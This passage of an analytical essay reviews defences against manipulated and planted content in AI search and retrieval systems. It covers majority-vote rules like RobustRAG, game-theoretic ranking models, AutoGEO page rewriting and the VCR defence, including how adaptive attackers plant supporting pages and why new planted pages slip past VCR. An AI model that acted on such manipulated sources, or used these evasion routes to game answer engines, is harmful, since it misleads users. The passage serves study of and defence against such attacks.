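All of these rules can reject true claims that have few sources. A rule that stops any single planted passage from changing the answer also stops any single correct passage from changing it. For example, RobustRAG, like a majority vote, would drop the first page to name PayPal's new chief executive if the other nine results were older.

Suppose 1,000 questions each have two possible answers and only one page, and the pages are right 80% of the time. A system that follows the page gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, while a system that requires two independent sources answers none of the questions. Now suppose planters wrote some of the pages, and theirs are always wrong, while the rest are still right 80% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, requiring a second source is better only if planters wrote more than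 37.5% of the pages, because a page is then wrong more often than right.

Whether a system should follow a page or refuse to answer depends partly on the stakes. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, following a page that is right 80% of the time only breaks even, and any chance that the page was planted makes refusing better. A system that advises on drug doses should therefore require stronger evidence than one that reports who runs a company. Often the best choice is to give the claim, say that one page supports it, and say who wrote the page, so that readers can weigh the stakes themselves.

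### When authors respond to the ranking

So far we have treated pages as fixed, but authors revise their pages to suit a search engine's ranking. The standard theory of ranking leaves this out. Under the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977, a search engine should order documents by their probability of being relevant to the query. This order is best for the user if the documents are fixed, all users want the same thing, and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others.

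*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models publishers who choose what to write in response to the ranking. It assumes that users read only the top result and that a publisher gains exactly as much as the user does. If each document covers one topic and every publisher writes equally well, the probability ranking principle is still the best rule, but it can fail when some publishers write better than others.

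This small game has the same structure as their proof. Each day, 100 people search for advice on colds and 100 for advice on sleep. A general health site can write a page on colds worth 0.62 to each reader or a page on sleep worth 0.60. A cold specialist can write a page on colds worth 0.60 or a page on sleep worth 0.02. Each site publishes one page. The table gives the total value to each site's readers, with the general site first, under two ranking rules. The first rule always puts the better page on top. The second does the same unless two pages on a topic are nearly equal, in which case a coin toss decides the order.

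| General site writes on | Specialist writes on | Better page first | Coin toss between near-equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colds | Colds | 62, 0 | 31, 30 |
| Colds | Sleep | 62, 2 | 62, 2 |
| Sleep | Colds | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Sleep | Sleep | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |

If the better page always comes first, the general site gets 62 from colds and 60 from sleep whatever the specialist does, so it writes about colds. The specialist can't beat it there, so it writes a poor page about sleep, and users get 64 in total. With the coin toss, the specialist does best on colds whatever the general site does. The general site would then get only 31 from colds, so it moves to sleep, and users get 120.

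If the pages stayed the same, the coin toss would give users worse results. But once both publishers have adjusted to it, they write on different topics and the engine never tosses the coin. The general site's tiny advantage on colds no longer wins it every reader, so it has no reason to crowd out a specialist who is nearly as good.

Ben Basat and colleagues prove that ranking the best page first can deprive users of up to half the achievable value. With two publishers, a rule that tosses a coin between close competitors guarantees that the best achievable total is at most 1.683 times what users get. No rule that judges only the pages on the topic searched for can guarantee a ratio below 1.5 in every two-publisher game.

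The principle can also fail when pages cover more than one topic. Suppose there are two publishers, two thirds of searches concern colds and one third sleep, and a page that covers both topics is almost as useful on each as a dedicated page. If the engine always ranks dedicated pages first, both publishers will write only about colds, and people looking for information on sleep will find nothing. Sometimes ranking the mixed page first gives publishers a reason to keep covering sleep.

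These theorems assume an idealised engine that knows how good each page is, and publishers who never gain by misleading anyone. Ben Basat and colleagues leave conflicting interests to later work. The theorems still undermine the reliability figure of 0.8, because a rule that rewards certain pages changes which pages people write. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) argue that the consequences go well beyond fighting spam. In *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) add that authors' revisions can make search results worse even when the revised pages are good, and propose relevance scores that take authors' incentives into account.

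### Paying for facts that can be checked

With AI search, authors compete to be cited in answers as well as to rank highly. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulates this competition as a repeated game. In each round, a program called AutoGEO is given the platform's latest defence and rewrites certain pages so that the answer engine will cite them more. The platform then receives the original and rewritten pages, tries to infer the rewriting strategy, and updates its defence.

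When the engine used an ordinary defence, a warning in its prompt, the game deteriorated into what Xu and colleagues call a citation war. Over five rounds on shopping questions, the rewritten pages became worse than the originals and gathered unsupported claims, and the answers became less useful. Platforms have difficulty penalising manipulation because its signs often accompany quality. A clear heading or a statistic near the top, for example, may attract citations because it helps readers. If these signs are correlated closely enough with quality, the platform's best response in the model is to stop penalising manipulation altogether.

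Xu and colleagues therefore reward pages as well as penalising them. Their system, VCR, has a language model count the factual claims, figures and named citations that the rewritten page makes more prominent and that the original page supports. If a page about earphones now leads with the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, it earns credit for three facts. New phrases such as "industry-leading" earn nothing and may count as manipulation. The system subtracts the credit, up to a cap, from a suspicion score and moves less suspicious pages higher, without removing any.

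The table shows results for the shopping questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the answer engine. A language model assigned the last two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Visibility taken from rewritten pages | Their visibility compared with the originals | Factuality of rewritten pages | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.778 | 0.506 |
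| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | 0.788 | 0.515 |
| Delete promotional phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | 0.785 | 0.515 |
| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% | 0.820 | 0.520 |

Xu and colleagues' main measure adds the first two columns of figures. VCR had the highest sum in all nine combinations of question set and engine, beating the best alternative by 12.1 points on average. However, the sum favours lenient defences. Suppose rewriting raises a page's visibility from 0.20 to 0.25, and a defence brings it back to 0.21. The defence has cut the page's visibility by 16% and left it 5% above its original level, for a sum of 21. A defence that did nothing would score 0 plus 25. The sum can also be positive only if rewriting raises visibility in the first place.

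The direct quality scores are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. The gain in the pages' factuality is clear, but answers improved by only 0.005 over the next-best defence. Xu and colleagues describe the outcome as a win for both sides because they treat any change of up to five points in the page authors' visibility as no change. Visibility fell slightly, by 1.2 to 4.8 points, in eight of the nine combinations, so page authors probably lost a little visibility overall.

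Two tests of VCR used attackers who adapt. In the first, the rewriting program knew the exact rule, and VCR's total score fell but stayed well above that of the prompt warning. In the second, the attacker created a separate page that supported his invented claims. If the system accepted this page as evidence, it missed many of the inventions, so VCR checks a page's claims only against an earlier version of that page.

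That choice limits what "verifiable" means, because a false claim in the original page still counts as supported, and the author earns credit for making it more prominent. A new page has no earlier version, so it can't earn credit. Under the published algorithm, its suspicion score is also zero, because that score depends on the size of the edits. Most planted documents are new pages, so VCR offers little protection against them beyond its general warning to the engine.

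The reward also doesn't discourage omission. An earphone maker who leads with the battery life and leaves out the failure rate gets full credit, since every fact he states is in the original. In economists' terms, VCR makes invention less profitable and so moves authors from cheap talk towards verifiable disclosure, where the clever arguer can still mislead people by reporting only favourable evidence. A platform could try to credit unfavourable facts as well, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that, and the authors in their study were programs that rewrote text, not people with products to sell.

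### Rules that never settle

In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (July 2026), Dekel, Madmon and colleagues studied whether such competition ever reaches a stable state. They represent each page as a point in space and each answer as an average of the pages closest to the question, mixed with the platform's prior view. Publishers take turns moving their pages to gain a larger share of the citations, but are penalized for moving away from what they originally wanted to say.

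The result depends on how the platform shares out citations. Suppose it cites only the page closest to its answer, and the citation is worth 1. Two publishers start equally far away, and matching the answer exactly would cost either of them 0.8. Each can win by moving slightly closer than the other, so they keep moving closer until one matches the answer. The other can now only tie, which would bring 0.5 at a cost of 0.8, so he returns to his original page. The winner then moves almost all the way back to hers, since she needs to be only slightly closer than he is. He can then move closer than her at little cost, and the cycle repeats.

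In their simulations, with five publishers in two dimensions and up to 1,000 steps, this winner-takes-all rule almost never settled. Two rules that share citations more gradually did much better. One, under which a publisher's share rises linearly with relevance, provably settles if the answer draws on every publisher. The other, called softmax, settled in every simulation of that kind, though Dekel and colleagues show that a steep enough version can cycle. Neither rule is guaranteed to settle when the answer draws on only the closest few pages, as it usually does in retrieval systems.

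Stability didn't always benefit users. Winner-takes-all usually produced more relevant answers and citations, because publishers worked harder to match what users wanted. However, answers were less relevant when the platform relied entirely on the publishers' pages. The gradual rules left publishers better off, so a platform's best choice depends on how much weight it gives to users and to publishers.

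This model defines relevance as distance and doesn't represent whether a page is true. A false page close to the answer does as well as a true one, so the simulations can't show which rule would lead authors to write more accurate pages.

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, studied regularisation, a training technique that keeps a ranking formula's weights small. They used data from competitions in which students edited documents to make them rank as high as possible. For a formula that adds up weighted features, the change in a document's score is at most the size of the edit times the size of the weights, so smaller weights limit how much a small edit can change the score. In the competitions, more heavily regularised formulas produced steadier rankings, and a simple formula produced steadier rankings than a more complex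 one.

A steady ranking is useful because an author gains less from adding a few words to match a query. But Goren and colleagues measured how much the order changed, not whether the right documents were on top, and a steady ranking can keep a false page first. The students in their study were competing for rank in a search engine. No AI system wrote an answer, and the students had no product or cause of their own to promote.
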